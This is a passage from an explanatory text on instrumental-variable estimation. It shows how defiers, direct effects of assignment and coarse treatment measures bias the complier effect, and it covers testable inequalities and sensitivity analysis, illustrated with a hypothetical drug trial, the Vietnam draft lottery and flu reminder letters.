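Now let λ = P(defier) / (P(complier) − P(defier)), the share of defiers divided by the uptake gap. The share of compliers divided by the same gap is 1 + λ, so

ratio = (1 + λ)C − λF = C − λ(F − C)

In a population with 55 per cent compliers, whom the drug helps by 30 points, and 5 per cent defiers, whom it harms by 20, λ = 0.05/0.50 = 0.1, and the ratio is 0.30 − 0.1 × (−0.20 − 0.30) = 0.35. The ratio is too high because the advice leads defiers to avoid a drug that would harm them, and the calculation counts their better health as a benefit of taking it.

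The physician in the worked trial must infer the complier effect, C, from the ratio of 0.30. If 5 per cent of the patients were defiers whom the drug harmed by 20 points, C would be about 25 points.

In the formula, defiers cause no error if there are none (λ = 0) or if the drug affects them and the compliers equally (F = C), however many defiers there are. The textbook equation gives the treatment a single effect, β₁, for everyone. This implies that F equals C, so monotonicity does not appear as a separate assumption. *Two stage least squares estimation of average causal effects*, by Angrist and Imbens, notes that evaluation research in economics typically relied on such constant-coefficient models.

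When effects differ between people, the error can be serious. Suppose 60 per cent of patients are compliers, whose chance of a cure the drug raises by 10 percentage points, and 20 per cent are defiers, whose chance it raises by 30. Per hundred patients, the advice produces 6 extra cures among compliers and prevents 6 among defiers, so the ratio is zero even though the drug benefits both groups. Imbens and Angrist used the possibility of exact cancellation to argue for monotonicity.

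Imbens considers the problem mild if defiers are few compared with compliers. De Chaisemartin considers defiers a serious concern, because a weighted difference between two effects can be a very misleading measure of either. Both positions fit the formula. A small share of defiers can badly distort the estimate when the assignment hardly affects uptake, but it matters much less when the uptake gap is large. With a gap of 50 points, 5 per cent defiers make λ equal to 0.1. With a gap of 6 points, as in the family-size data, the same 5 per cent would make it 0.83. If the effects were again 30 points for compliers and −20 for defiers, the ratio would be 72 points instead of 35.

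### Equality for each person or only on average

The exclusion restriction applies to every individual, which is more than the theorem needs. Among the 20 always-takers, the advice might help one patient recover and keep another ill, perhaps by cheering the first and worrying the second. The restriction would fail for these two patients, but the number of recoveries would be 18 under either recommendation. The always-takers' term in the sum would therefore still be zero, because it depends only on the average effect among them.

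Researchers have proposed several weaker versions. Imbens describes one from 2000, by Keisuke Hirano and co-workers, that requires only that Y(0,d) and Y(1,d) have the same distribution, and an earlier one by Charles Manski that requires only that they have the same average. For an outcome like cured or not cured, these two versions are equivalent, because the cure rate fixes the whole distribution. For days in hospital they differ, because advice that shortened some stays and lengthened others could change the spread without changing the average. An assumption about averages also depends on the scale, since advice that leaves average days unchanged may change the average of their logarithm.

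Diegert, Masten and Poirier (2026), in *Assessing Sensitivity to IV Exclusion and Exogeneity without First Stage Monotonicity*, call the version about distributions "weak exclusion". They write that with a binary assignment and treatment, the ratio still equals the complier effect under "appropriate" conditions on random assignment, relevance and monotonicity. Those conditions matter because weak exclusion is defined for the population as a whole, while the proof removes the always-takers' and never-takers' terms one at a time.

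Weak exclusion can hold even when the ratio misses the complier effect. In a hypothetical case, suppose advice to take the drug raises never-takers' recovery by 10 points, because it at least gets them to rest. Suppose it would also lower always-takers' recovery by 15 points if they went without the drug, which they never do. Never-takers are 30 per cent of patients and always-takers 20 per cent, so the two effects cancel (0.30 × 10 = 0.20 × 15), and the population's recovery rate without the drug is the same under either advice. If the advice has no other direct effects, weak exclusion holds. But only the never-takers' gain occurs, and it adds 3 points to the effect of the advice on recovery. If the true complier effect is 30 points, the ratio is 0.18/0.50 = 0.36 instead of 0.30.

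Identifying the complier effect requires the averages to match within each type. The table shows what each version of the restriction supports, given random assignment and monotonicity.

| What stays the same under either advice, with uptake fixed | What follows |
|---|---|
| Each person's outcome | Everything below, and claims about individuals |
| The distribution of outcomes within each type | The complier effect, and the distribution of compliers' outcomes with and without the treatment |
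| The average outcome within each type | The complier effect |
| The average outcome in the whole population | Upper and lower limits on the average effect over everyone |

The limits in the last row are wide. In the arm advised to take the drug, 53 of 100 patients took it and recovered, and anywhere from none to all of the 30 who refused it might have recovered with it. So if everyone took the drug, between 53 and 83 per cent would recover. By the same reasoning, the other arm shows that between 26 and 46 per cent would recover if nobody took it. The average effect on all patients is therefore between 7 and 57 percentage points. For the flu vaccine, Imbens reports limits from a 24-point fall in hospitalisation to a 64-point rise, which are too wide to show whether the vaccine helps or harms.

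The strict version matters for questions about a particular patient. If an always-taker dies after a doctor recommends the drug, her family may want to know whether she would have lived had the doctor advised against it. Under the strict restriction, she would still have died, because she would have taken the drug anyway. The weaker versions don't settle the question, because they allow the recommendation to cause one always-taker's death as long as it prevents another's. Heckerman and Shachter's 1995 restatement is also strict, since it has to hold in every possible state of the world.

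## How a recommendation can affect outcomes by another route

Advice can help or harm a patient without changing whether she takes the drug. Dividing the intention-to-treat effect on outcomes by the intention-to-treat effect on uptake then includes that help or harm in the drug's estimated effect. Because of the division, even a small effect of this kind can cause a large error when the advice changes few patients' uptake.

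To find its size, keep random assignment and monotonicity but drop the exclusion restriction for non-compliers (always-takers and never-takers together). Their terms in the sum no longer vanish:

effect of advice on recovery = P(complier) × E[Y(1,1) − Y(0,0) | complier] + P(non-complier) × H

Here H is the average direct effect of the advice on non-compliers. For an always-taker the direct effect is Y(1,1) − Y(0,1), and for a never-taker it is Y(1,0) − Y(0,0). Dividing by the effect of the advice on uptake, which is still P(complier), gives

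ratio = E[Y(1,1) − Y(0,0) | complier] + H × P(non-complier) / P(complier)

The last term is the bias. Suppose that 3 in every 100 patients in the worked trial are never-takers who recover only if advised to take the drug, perhaps because the consultation frightens them into quitting smoking. They are 3 of the 50 non-compliers in each hundred, so H is 0.06. There is one non-complier for every complier, so the bias is 6 percentage points. If the drug's true effect on compliers is 30 points, the ratio is 0.36, as in the earlier example of never-takers who rested because of the advice.

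The physician, by contrast, knows the ratio and wants to know the drug's effect. Suppose the trial recorded 59 and 44 cures, as in the original table, but the advice itself caused three of the six recoveries among never-takers who were urged to take the drug. The drug's effect on compliers would then be 24 points, but the table would be the same.

Low uptake increases the error because the calculation divides the extra cures by the share of compliers. In the table, the direct effect stays at three extra cures per hundred patients and only the share of compliers changes.

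| Compliers | Error in the ratio |
|---|---|
| 80% | 4 points |
| 50% | 6 points |
| 12% | 25 points |
| 5% | 60 points |

A larger trial would not help, since it would only narrow the margin of error around the wrong number.

The recommendation may also affect compliers directly. If it adds h to every patient's chance of recovery, whatever they take, compliers contribute an error of h and non-compliers contribute h × P(non-complier)/P(complier), for a total of h/P(complier). If half the patients comply, a direct effect of 3 percentage points produces an error of 6 points.

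### Draft numbers and deaths

During the Vietnam War, the US government gave each date of birth a random number from 1 to 365 and called young men up in that order. It stopped at 195 for men born in 1950, 125 for those born in 1951 and 95 for those born in 1952. Angrist, Imbens and Rubin used the lottery to estimate how military service affected later mortality, and to examine how much the estimate depended on their assumptions. They found no statistically significant effect on deaths overall or on suicides.

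Angrist (1991), in *Instrumental Variables Estimation of Average Treatment Effects in Econometrics and Epidemiology*, had earlier worked through the figures for white men born in 1950.

| | Number up to 195 | Number above 195 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Served in the military | 35.27% | 19.33% | 15.94 points |
| Died during the study period | 2.04% | 1.95% | 0.09 points |

The ratio is 0.56 percentage points, which Angrist describes as a 25 per cent increase in the risk of death. Its standard error is 0.37 points, so the data are also consistent with no effect.

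Imbens considers separately for each type whether it is reasonable to assume that the number affected these men's deaths only through service. Always-takers would have volunteered with any number, so it probably made little difference to them. Never-takers with a disqualifying medical condition had no reason to react to it either. But a man who was fit and unwilling to serve may have reacted by prolonging his education or leaving the country.

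Panel data on individual men support the worry about education, though the direction differed by group. White men with a bad number were more likely to attend college the following year, while Black and low-income men with a bad number were less likely to attend and reported more delinquency.

Under monotonicity, never-takers made up about 65 per cent of the white men born in 1950 and compliers about 16 per cent, so there were about four never-takers for every complier. Suppose a low number raised never-takers' risk of death by 0.14 percentage points, or 14 deaths per 10,000 men, when about 195 per 10,000 were dying anyway. That alone would produce the whole estimated effect of 0.56 points, even if military service killed nobody after discharge. If a low number instead lowered never-takers' risk by 0.1 points, because staying in college made them healthier, the true effect of service on compliers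 would be about 0.97 points. I would not read much into the 0.56 in either case, given its standard error, but the formula shows that small effects on never-takers could heavily bias even a precise estimate.

The estimate for suicide is more precise. Combining three years of birth and two racial groups, Angrist found that service raised the probability of suicide by 0.258 percentage points, with a standard error of about 0.06. The exclusion restriction is a bigger concern here than sampling error, because months of dread or a disrupted education could plausibly affect the mental health of someone who never served.

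Whether the restriction is believable also depends on the outcome. Washington Monthly describes work by Robert Erikson and Laura Stoker, which found that men with low draft lottery numbers became more antiwar, more liberal and more likely to vote Democratic, and that military service did not account for the change. Using the lottery to estimate how service changes a man's politics would therefore give a badly misleading answer. The mortality estimate could still be right, because a change in a man's politics need not affect his risk of dying young.

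Nobody could have hidden the draft numbers from the men who held them. One alternative to hiding them is to study the effect of holding a low number, which requires only that the draw was random and is arguably the right measure of what the draft did to a generation. Another is to allow for a direct effect of the number and accept a range instead of a single estimate. *Conscription and Military Service* (2020) does this for later imprisonment, treating the lottery as a possibly invalid instrument. Men born in 1953 offer a partial check, because they received numbers but the government drafted none of them. Their numbers still affected who enlisted, though, so comparing men with low and high numbers would not isolate the direct effect.

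### Reminder letters to physicians

The flu-letter experiment from earlier sections took place at an American primary-care practice between 1978 and 1980. A computer generated a reminder letter when a patient with an appointment was eligible for a flu shot. Eligible patients were over 65 or had a condition such as asthma, diabetes or heart failure. Health officials already recommended vaccination for these patients, so it would have been hard to justify withholding the vaccine from a control group, but not withholding a reminder.

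McDonald, Hui and Tierney (1992), in *Effects of computer reminders for influenza vaccination on morbidity during influenza epidemics*, analysed 4,555 high-risk patients over the three winters. Physicians who received reminders vaccinated eligible patients twice as often as physicians who did not. As flu became more common from one winter to the next, the two groups' hospitalisation rates diverged, with lower rates among patients whose physicians got reminders. McDonald and colleagues concluded that the most likely explanation was "the greater use of influenza vaccine", which is the exclusion restriction in ordinary language.

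Hirano, Imbens and colleagues (2000) questioned the exclusion restriction in *Assessing the effect of an influenza vaccine in an encouragement design*, using data on 2,893 patients from 1980, a severe flu year. In the reminder group, 7.8 per cent of patients later went into hospital with respiratory problems, compared with 9.2 per cent in the group without reminders.

They fitted a Bayesian model that estimates a hospitalisation rate for each type of patient, adjusted for age and chronic lung disease. This let them drop the exclusion restriction for always-takers, never-takers or both. The table gives the estimated effect of the reminder on each type in percentage points, with standard deviations in brackets.

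| Types the reminder may affect directly | Compliers | Always-takers | Never-takers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | −8.2 (6.8) | 0 | 0 |
| Always-takers only | −3.7 (7.8) | −5.3 (3.2) | 0 |
| Never-takers only | −19.6 (14.7) | 0 | +2.2 (2.6) |
| Both | −16.8 (16.1) | −5.8 (3.3) | +2.5 (2.7) |

In the first row, the standard analysis, the vaccine appears to cut compliers' hospitalisation rate from 12.1 to 3.9 per cent. Hirano and colleagues consider the second row more plausible. Always-takers tended to be older and were more likely to have lung disease, so a physician reminded about flu might well have told them to avoid crowds, given them other treatment or vaccinated them earlier. A physician who thought a patient's risk too low to justify a flu shot would have had less reason to do anything else for them.

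In the second row, the reminder helps always-takers slightly more than compliers, and always-takers are also more common, at about 19 per cent of patients compared with 12 per cent. Per hundred patients, the reminder prevents about 1.0 hospitalisations among always-takers and 0.4 among compliers. So about 70 per cent of the benefit goes to always-takers, whose vaccination status it does not change. An analyst who assumed exclusion and divided the total of 1.4 by the complier share would get an effect of 12 percentage points, but the model's estimate for compliers is less than 4.

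Everyone who gets vaccinated without a reminder is an always-taker, so the model can estimate always-takers' hospitalisation rate without a reminder, which is 11.4 per cent. The vaccinated patients in the reminder group are a mixture of always-takers and compliers, and their rate is only about 7 per cent. Either the reminder did nothing for always-takers and vaccinated compliers had a remarkably low rate, or always-takers did better with the reminder than without it.

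The evidence for the second explanation is suggestive at best. The effect of −5.3 points is less than two standard deviations from zero. Without the exclusion restriction, the data no longer determine how to divide the benefit between the two types, so the answer depends on the form of the model and its prior distribution. Like the simpler calculation described earlier, the model ignores that patients shared physicians. The example still undermines the common belief that an intention-to-treat effect is a cautious estimate of what a treatment does, because most of the 1.4 points here may have nothing to do with additional vaccinations. It is not evidence that flu vaccines don't work.

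The patients came from a larger trial of preventive-care reminders, so the same physicians may have received prompts about other kinds of care that keep people out of hospital. Those prompts could also have affected outcomes.

Blinding would block most of these routes, because physicians could not adjust a patient's other care in response. It would also address direct effects on compliers, which Hirano and colleagues allow for even when they impose both of the other restrictions. But it would mean giving some high-risk patients a dummy injection instead of the vaccine, which the reminder design was meant to avoid.

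A placebo letter would make the exclusion restriction easier to defend. The control physicians could receive a letter that warned of the coming flu season and named the patients at risk, but did not mention vaccination. Both groups would be equally alert to flu, and the remaining difference would come from the request to vaccinate. A letter about an unrelated subject would not work as well, since it would control for receiving mail but not for thinking about flu. But the flu warning would lead some control physicians to vaccinate more patients. This would leave fewer compliers, which would magnify the bias from any direct effect that the placebo letter failed to remove.

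### Incentives that people would have responded to anyway

In the first two cases, the direct effect came from how people reacted to news. Ordinary economic incentives can also produce a direct effect. *The Economics of Exclusion Restrictions in IV Models* (Jones, 2015) shows this with two examples about education and earnings.

The first example is a randomly assigned tuition subsidy. Always-takers would attend college without it, so for them the subsidy is extra money. If tuition is p and students pay a share θ of it, the subsidy leaves each always-taker better off by (1 − θ)p. People with more money usually choose to work a little less, so the subsidy tends to lower always-takers' later earnings without changing their education. This pulls down average earnings in the subsidised group, and the analyst underestimates how much college raises earnings.

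Jones estimates the size of this error using figures from other studies. In one, a university replaced student loans with grants, and graduates' annual earnings fell by $2,657, about 5 per cent of the $51,025 base. Another suggests that subsidies raise college attendance by about half, which implies two always-takers for every complier. The bias is therefore 2 × (−0.05) = −0.10. If the usual calculation gives a return to college of 0.22 on a logarithmic scale, the corrected figure is 0.32, an increase of 45 per cent.

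The 0.32 is reliable only if an effect from one university's aid policy also applies to a different subsidy and different students. The correction could even have the opposite sign. Jones notes that students relieved of tuition costs might invest more in their skills or search longer for a good job, which would raise their earnings.

The second example concerns never-takers. Some laws require pupils to stay in school until a certain age, so a pupil's date of birth can determine whether he is legally bound to finish the final year. The never-takers are pupils who leave early regardless of the law. Those bound by it may pay a fine or spend time and effort avoiding detection, and earn less as a result. The law then lowers average earnings in the group it binds, which has more schooling, for a reason unrelated to schooling, and the ratio again understates the extra year's effect on earnings.

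Jones compares the subsidy with an objection that Mark Rosenzweig and Kenneth Wolpin raised in 2000 to the family-size studies. Two children of the same sex can share clothes, which saves their parents money and might affect how much the mother works, whether or not she has a third child. The saving is presumably small. But only about 6 per cent of the mothers were compliers, so there were nearly 16 non-compliers for each complier. If the saving made non-compliers just 1 percentage point less likely to work, the estimated effect of a third child on employment would be off by almost 16 percentage points.

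When the incentive is a subsidy, making it larger may not do much to solve the problem. A larger subsidy can reduce the magnification by increasing the number of compliers, but it also gives always-takers more money and so has a larger direct effect on them.

Jones suggests adding another random assignment to the experiment. Some students who are not offered the subsidy would receive a cash payment of the same value, (1 − θ)p, whether or not they go to college. Everyone who attends college without the subsidy is an always-taker, so comparing the later earnings of these students with and without the cash measures how the extra money affects always-takers. The researcher can then subtract the resulting bias from the ratio.

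This comparison works only if the cash doesn't lead anyone to enrol. The researcher can check by comparing attendance with and without the payment. I suspect the check would often fail among poor students, who may stay away because they lack cash. The college-goers who received cash would then include some students who enrolled because of it, so the comparison would no longer be only between always-takers.

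### Different doses recorded as "taken"

A recommendation can have a direct effect through the treatment itself if researchers record uptake too coarsely. Suppose the always-takers in the worked trial finish the course of pills if advised to take the drug but stop halfway if advised against it. Their recorded uptake is 1 in both arms. If finishing the course cures two more of every 20 always-takers, the advice produces two extra cures per hundred patients, none of them among compliers, and the ratio rises from 0.30 to 0.34.

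This counts as another route even though the drug cured those two patients, because the restriction requires Y(1,1) to equal Y(0,1), and for them the two differ. The stable unit treatment value assumption, introduced earlier as the assumption of no interference, also requires that a treatment not come in different versions with different effects. This second requirement is meant to rule out such cases.

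The earlier cases may have the same problem. If the reminder led physicians to vaccinate always-takers in October instead of December, part of its direct effect on them came from earlier vaccination. To get better terms of service, many men with low draft numbers volunteered before they could be called up, so "served" covered different experiences for men with low and high numbers.

Tsao, Muandet and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Aggregation*, study treatments that add several components into one number, such as years of education or calories eaten. Their model is linear. Suppose there are two components that count equally towards the total. The instrument changes them by δ₁ and δ₂, and a unit of each changes the outcome by β₁ and β₂. Then

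ratio = (β₁δ₁ + β₂δ₂) / (δ₁ + δ₂)

Suppose a year of academic study raises later pay by 10 per cent and a year of vocational study raises it by 5 per cent. The estimated effect of a year of study then depends on which scholarship scheme the researcher uses as the instrument.

| Scheme | Change in academic study | Change in vocational study | Ratio, per year of education |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | +0.8 years | +0.2 years | 9% |
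| B | +0.2 years | +0.8 years | 6% |
| C | +1.0 years | −0.8 years | 30% |

Schemes A and B give different averages of the two returns. Scheme C mostly moves students from vocational to academic courses. It raises pay by 6 per cent but adds only 0.2 years of education in total, so the ratio is 30 per cent per year, three times the higher of the two returns. If the fall in vocational study exactly offset the rise in academic study, the scheme would affect pay without changing measured education.

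Tsao and colleagues argue that "the effect of a year of education" has no single value here, because a government that adds a year has to decide what pupils will study in it. They find that the ratio still gives the right answer if the components' effects are proportional to their weights in the total, which here means that both kinds of study are equally valuable, or if the policy changes the components in the same proportions as the instrument did. They regard both conditions as contrived. The second seems less far-fetched to me when the policy is to offer the same scholarship to more people, but a government considering that could use the intention-to-treat effect instead of the ratio.

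Researchers can address this by measuring uptake more finely, for example by counting pills, recording vaccination dates or separating academic from vocational study. If uptake is recorded as none, half or all of a course, an always-taker who finishes only when advised to now counts as receiving a different treatment because of the advice, so the exclusion restriction no longer requires her outcome to stay the same. But one recommendation cannot separate the effects of two components of treatment, such as starting a drug and finishing the course. Researchers would need a second random assignment to do that. For example, they could randomly advise some patients to start the drug, then randomly choose some of those who start it to receive a reminder to finish.

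Researchers could also standardise the treatment so that they have less to measure. If a nurse gives every patient who accepts the drug one fixed dose on the same day, "taken" means the same thing in both arms. The trials in which Imbens considers the exclusion restriction safe are single-dose as well as double-blind, and blinding alone would not stop patients from taking different amounts of what they are given.

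## What data can and cannot show about the assumption

In the earlier example, 3 in every 100 patients refused the drug but recovered because the consultation frightened them into quitting smoking. In the physician's records, they look like anyone else who refused the drug and recovered. To show that the exclusion restriction fails for one of these patients, the physician would need to see both Y(1,0) and Y(0,0), the patient's outcomes without the drug under each recommendation. Each patient hears only one recommendation, so the physician can never see both.

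If there are no defiers, researchers can see how never-takers fare after advice to take the drug, but they can't tell never-takers from compliers in the other arm. They therefore can't compare never-takers' average outcomes between the arms, so no trial result can confirm the assumption. Some results can refute it, though, because no mix of patients who satisfied it could have produced them.

### The instrumental inequality

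Pearl (1995), in *On the Testability of Causal Models with Latent and Instrumental Variables*, derived a condition that the data must meet if the exclusion restriction holds and assignment is random. At the time, Imbens and Angrist, among others, held that these assumptions were untestable even with a randomised instrument. Pearl's condition, the instrumental inequality, is that for each uptake d:

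Σ_y max_z P(y,d | z) ≤ 1

For d = 1, the analyst finds the share of each arm that took the drug and recovered, and keeps the larger share. The analyst does the same for patients who took the drug and stayed ill, then adds the two shares kept.

To see why the sum can't exceed 1, suppose that 60 per cent of the arm advised to take the drug took it and recovered, while 50 per cent of the arm advised against it took it and stayed ill. Random assignment gives both arms the same mix of patients. So 60 per cent of all patients would take the drug and recover if advised to take it, and 50 per cent would take it and stay ill if advised against it. These groups add up to 110 per cent, so at least 10 per cent of patients belong to both. These patients would take the drug either way, but the advice would change their outcome, which the exclusion restriction forbids.

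Pearl compares the condition to Bell's inequality in quantum physics, which limits the correlations that a hidden common cause can produce. Here the hidden cause is whatever makes takers differ from non-takers. It can explain only a limited difference between arms among patients with the same uptake.

The worked trial meets the condition.

| | Larger share, cured | Larger share, not cured | Sum |
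|---|---|---|---|
| Took the drug | 0.53 | 0.17 | 0.70 |
| Did not take it | 0.26 | 0.54 | 0.80 |

This result is almost no evidence for the assumption, because the trial could hardly have failed the test. The sum for takers can exceed 1 only if the uptake rates in the two arms add up to more than 1. Here they add up to 0.90, so that sum could not have exceeded 1 whatever happened to the takers' health. The rates of going without the drug add up to 1.10, so the sum for non-takers could have exceeded 1, but only if nearly everyone who went without the drug recovered in one arm and stayed ill in the other. Pearl says only that the test can "screen out very bad would-be instruments".

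An outcome with many values, such as days in hospital, allows more checks. *Testing Exclusion and Shape Restrictions in Potential Outcomes Models* (2025) gives the general version, in which the analyst can divide the possible outcomes into any two sets and apply the same reasoning.

### Sharper inequalities without defiers

Adding monotonicity makes the test stricter. Pearl gives the conditions, which come from earlier work with Balke, for each outcome y:

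P(y, D=1 | Z=1) ≥ P(y, D=1 | Z=0)

P(y, D=0 | Z=0) ≥ P(y, D=0 | Z=1)

Patients who take the drug despite being advised not to are always-takers. In the arm advised to take it, the same kinds of patients would also take it, along with the compliers, and under the exclusion restriction they would fare the same. Advising patients to take the drug therefore can't lower the share who take it and recover, or the share who take it and stay ill. By the same reasoning about never-takers, the advice can't raise the share who go without the drug and recover, or the share who go without it and stay ill.

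| Patients per 100 | Advised to take it | Advised against it | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Took it, cured | 53 | 18 | 35 |
| Took it, not cured | 17 | 2 | 15 |
| Did not take it, cured | 6 | 26 | 20 |
| Did not take it, not cured | 24 | 54 | 30 |

All four differences go in the required direction, so the worked trial passes again. The last column counts compliers. Of the 50 compliers, 35 recover with the drug and 20 recover without it. A difference in the wrong direction would mean a negative number of compliers.

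If 3 in every 100 people are never-takers who recover only because of the advice, the number of refusers who recover in the advised arm rises from 6 to 9, and the number who stay ill falls from 24 to 21. The last two differences become 17 and 33, still in the right direction, and Pearl's sums remain 0.70 and 0.80. The data pass both tests, but the ratio is 0.36, while the drug's true effect on compliers is 0.30. An analyst would wrongly conclude that 17 of 50 compliers recover without the drug, when 20 do.

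A far larger violation would also satisfy all the inequalities. Of the 30 never-takers, 24 would stay ill if advised against the drug. Advice to take it could rescue 20 of them, bringing the refusers' recoveries to 26. The ratio would then be 0.70, more than twice the true effect. An inequality would fail only if the advice rescued at least 21.

In a real trial, chance can also push a difference the wrong way. Kitagawa's *A Test for Instrument Validity* (2015) allows for this and for outcomes with many values. If 6 per cent of the arm advised against the drug took it and spent 10 to 12 days in hospital, compared with 3 per cent of the arm advised to take it, that would imply that minus 3 per cent of patients are compliers with such a stay. The test takes the largest such shortfall, weighted by its sampling error, and uses resampling to check whether chance could explain it. According to *Instrument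 Validity for Heterogeneous Causal Effects* (2020), Kitagawa was the first to prove that these inequalities are sharp, meaning that data that satisfy them always fit some population in which all the assumptions hold.

Two other tests use the same idea. Martin Huber and Giovanni Mellace (2015) compare averages. In the worked trial, 90 per cent of the always-takers advised against the drug were cured. Of the 70 patients who were advised to take the drug and did, 20 are always-takers, and any 20 of those 70 must have a cure rate between 15 and 100 per cent. Since 90 per cent is in that range, the trial passes. Ismael Mourifié and Yuanyuan Wan (2017) rewrite the inequalities as conditions that must hold at each value of the outcome, which lets researchers test them with existing software.

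A violation that goes undetected in the whole trial may be detectable in a subgroup. Suppose 10 of every 100 patients are heavy smokers, and the three rescued never-takers are the only never-takers among them. When advised to take the drug, these three refuse it and recover. In the other arm, eight heavy smokers abstain. If five are compliers and two of those recover, only two of the eight recover, because the three never-takers do not recover without the advice. More heavy smokers abstain and recover in the advised arm than in the other, so the subgroup fails the test that the whole trial passed. *Instrument Validity Tests with Causal Forests* uses machine learning to search for such subgroups, and applies the method to the draft lottery and the family-size data. *Testing Instrument Validity with Covariates* (2021) also takes people's characteristics into account, and allows for several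 instruments.

All these tests examine exclusion, random assignment and monotonicity together. If a randomised trial fails one, either the advice had a direct effect or there were defiers, and the test doesn't show which. *A Practical Guide to Instrumental Variables Methods with Heterogeneous Treatment Effects* (Słoczyński, Sun and Uysal, 2026) notes that the large theoretical literature on these tests has had little influence on applied work. That is a pity, since the checks take almost no effort, but passing them is only weak evidence that the assumptions hold.

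Data can fail to show even this much when uptake is measured more finely. Pearl conjectured that if uptake is continuous, such as an exact dose, any data are compatible with a valid instrument. *Non-testability of instrument validity under continuous endogenous variables* (2018) confirms that validity is then untestable without further assumptions, such as monotonicity or limits on how abruptly uptake can change. The exclusion restriction requires a patient's outcome to be the same under both recommendations if their uptake is the same. When uptake is yes or no, and for example 70 per cent take the drug in one arm and 60 per cent in the other, some patients must have the same uptake under both recommendations. With exact doses, every patient's dose might differ slightly between the two. Recording doses therefore makes the exclusion restriction harder to test, even though it also makes it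 more believable for the reasons given earlier.

### People whose uptake does not respond

A more direct check is to find people whose uptake the assignment cannot change. If the pharmacist refuses the drug to patients with a certain allergy, advice to take it should make no difference to their recovery. Any difference between the arms among these patients, beyond chance, must have come by a route other than uptake. *Negative Control Falsification Tests for Instrumental Variable Designs* (Danieli, Nevo and colleagues, 2025) places the usual checks on instruments among tests that use "negative controls", variables that stand in for a suspected source of bias. The allergy check is informative about other patients only to the extent that allergic patients resemble them. For example, patients who know they can't have the drug may pay less attention to the rest of the consultation.

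Never-takers are a natural group to check, but researchers can identify them in only one arm. In *The Effects of Vietnam-Era Military Service on the Long-Term Health of Veterans*, Wang, Flores and Flores-Lagunes (2021) therefore calculated a range for the draft lottery's direct effect on never-takers. They studied men born between 1948 and 1952, using data from 1974 to 2013 from the National Health Interview Survey, a large American household survey. They used confidential birth dates to find each man's lottery number. They first adjusted for month of birth, because men born late in the year tended to get lower numbers in the 1969 draw.

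The method keeps random assignment and monotonicity but drops the exclusion restriction. About 65 per cent of the men were never-takers and 14 per cent compliers. Men who had low numbers and did not serve were all never-takers, so the survey measures their health directly. Of every 100 men who had high numbers and did not serve, about 82 were never-takers and 18 compliers. The never-takers' average health cannot have been better than that of the healthiest 82 or worse than that of the least healthy 82. Comparing these two limits with the average health of never-takers who had low numbers gives a range for the direct effect. If the range excludes zero and the other assumptions hold, the exclusion restriction fails.

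Wang and colleagues applied this method to general health, smoking, drinking and dozens of chronic conditions, with separate estimates for white and non-white men in four survey periods. Every 95 per cent confidence interval included zero, although the estimated range for smoking between 1982 and 1996 did not. They concluded that the exclusion restriction is plausible here, but stressed that they had tested only one of its implications. Kitagawa's test and Mourifié and Wan's test also gave no evidence against the lottery's validity as an instrument in studies of earnings.

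These results are less reassuring than they sound. Suppose that 12 of every 100 men with high numbers who did not serve have a condition that limits their activities. All 12 could be compliers, or all 12 could be among the 82 never-takers, so the never-takers' rate is between 0 and 15 per cent. The check would detect harm from a low number if it pushed the never-takers' rate above 15 per cent. But it could never detect an improvement in their health, because their rate can't fall below zero. A low number might improve their health by keeping them in college, which is one of the main reasons for doubting the exclusion restriction.

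Even harmful effects can be too small for this check to detect. In the earlier mortality figures, an increase of 0.14 percentage points in never-takers' risk of death would account for the whole estimated effect of service. But if the death rate among men with high numbers who did not serve was about 1.95 per cent, never-takers' risk would have to rise by nearly half a percentage point before the check could detect it, however large the sample.

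For a binary outcome such as cured or not cured, the check on never-takers is equivalent to the second line of the sharper inequalities. In the worked trial, it bounds the direct effect of the advice on never-takers between −67 and +20 percentage points. With the 3-in-100 violation, the range is −57 to +30, which includes both the true effect of +10 and zero.

A stronger assumption can make a check of the exclusion restriction more informative, but that assumption may also be wrong. Chen, Flores and Flores-Lagunes (2018), in *Bounds on Average Treatment Effects with an Invalid Instrument*, studied a 2008 lottery in which Oregon let randomly chosen low-income adults apply for Medicaid, the public health insurance programme. They replaced the exclusion restriction with assumptions about the order of average outcomes within or between types. For several outcomes, the usual estimate of the complier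 effect fell outside the resulting range. Either the exclusion restriction or the replacement assumptions must be wrong, but we can't tell which from the data. If the exclusion restriction is wrong, the usual estimates are too high, though not by enough to change the original study's broad conclusions.

### How large a violation would matter

Nobody can confirm the exclusion restriction, but a researcher can use sensitivity analysis to find how far it would have to fail before the conclusion changed. With the 3-in-100 violation, the trial records 62 cures among patients advised to take the drug and 44 among the others, an 18-point effect. The physician doesn't know about the three never-takers, but is willing to assume that at most 3 in 100 patients are non-compliers whose recovery depends directly on the advice.

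Each such patient can add or remove at most one cure per hundred, so the compliers' contribution to the 18 points is between 15 and 21. Dividing by the 50-point difference in uptake gives a complier effect between 0.30 and 0.42. The true value is at the bottom of this range because all three direct effects are in the same direction. A physician who was sure that the advice could not directly harm anyone could narrow the range to 0.30 to 0.36.

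Duarte (2026), in *A General Approach for Assessing Sensitivity to Violations of Causal Assumptions*, develops this idea into a general method. The researcher chooses θ, the largest share of people for whom the assumption might fail, and computes every effect that is still compatible with the data. For the exclusion restriction, θ includes compliers as well as non-compliers. If the advice affects compliers directly, the drug's effect on them may depend on which advice they heard, so Duarte averages the effect over the two recommendations. When θ is small, the limits in a trial like this one are

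(effect of advice on recovery ± θ) / (effect of advice on uptake)

With θ = 0.03, this again gives 0.30 to 0.42. Duarte also reports a "robustness value" of 0.18, the smallest θ at which the data no longer determine whether the effect is positive or negative. The conclusion that the drug helps compliers would therefore hold even under quite a large violation.

Duarte's own example is much more fragile. In an American experiment, researchers sent a random group of voters a message saying their turnout would be monitored and reported to their neighbours. Alexander Coppock and Donald Green later used the message as an instrument to study whether voting is habit-forming. The treatment was voting in the 2006 primary and the outcome voting in a later election. With data on 221,642 people, the usual method estimates that voting in the primary made compliers 12.8 percentage points more likely to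 vote in the later election, with a lower confidence limit of 10 points.

The robustness value is only 1.06 per cent. The two figures together imply that the message raised turnout in the later election by about 1 point. If about 1 in 94 people voted in the later election because they remembered the message, and not because they had voted in the primary, that could account for the whole increase. A message threatening to tell the neighbours could plausibly be that memorable. Voting may still be habit-forming, since the calculation assumes the worst case about who the 1 in 94 are, but the huge sample does not reduce this problem. Even if the exclusion restriction held, the same share of defiers would be enough to leave the direction of the effect uncertain.

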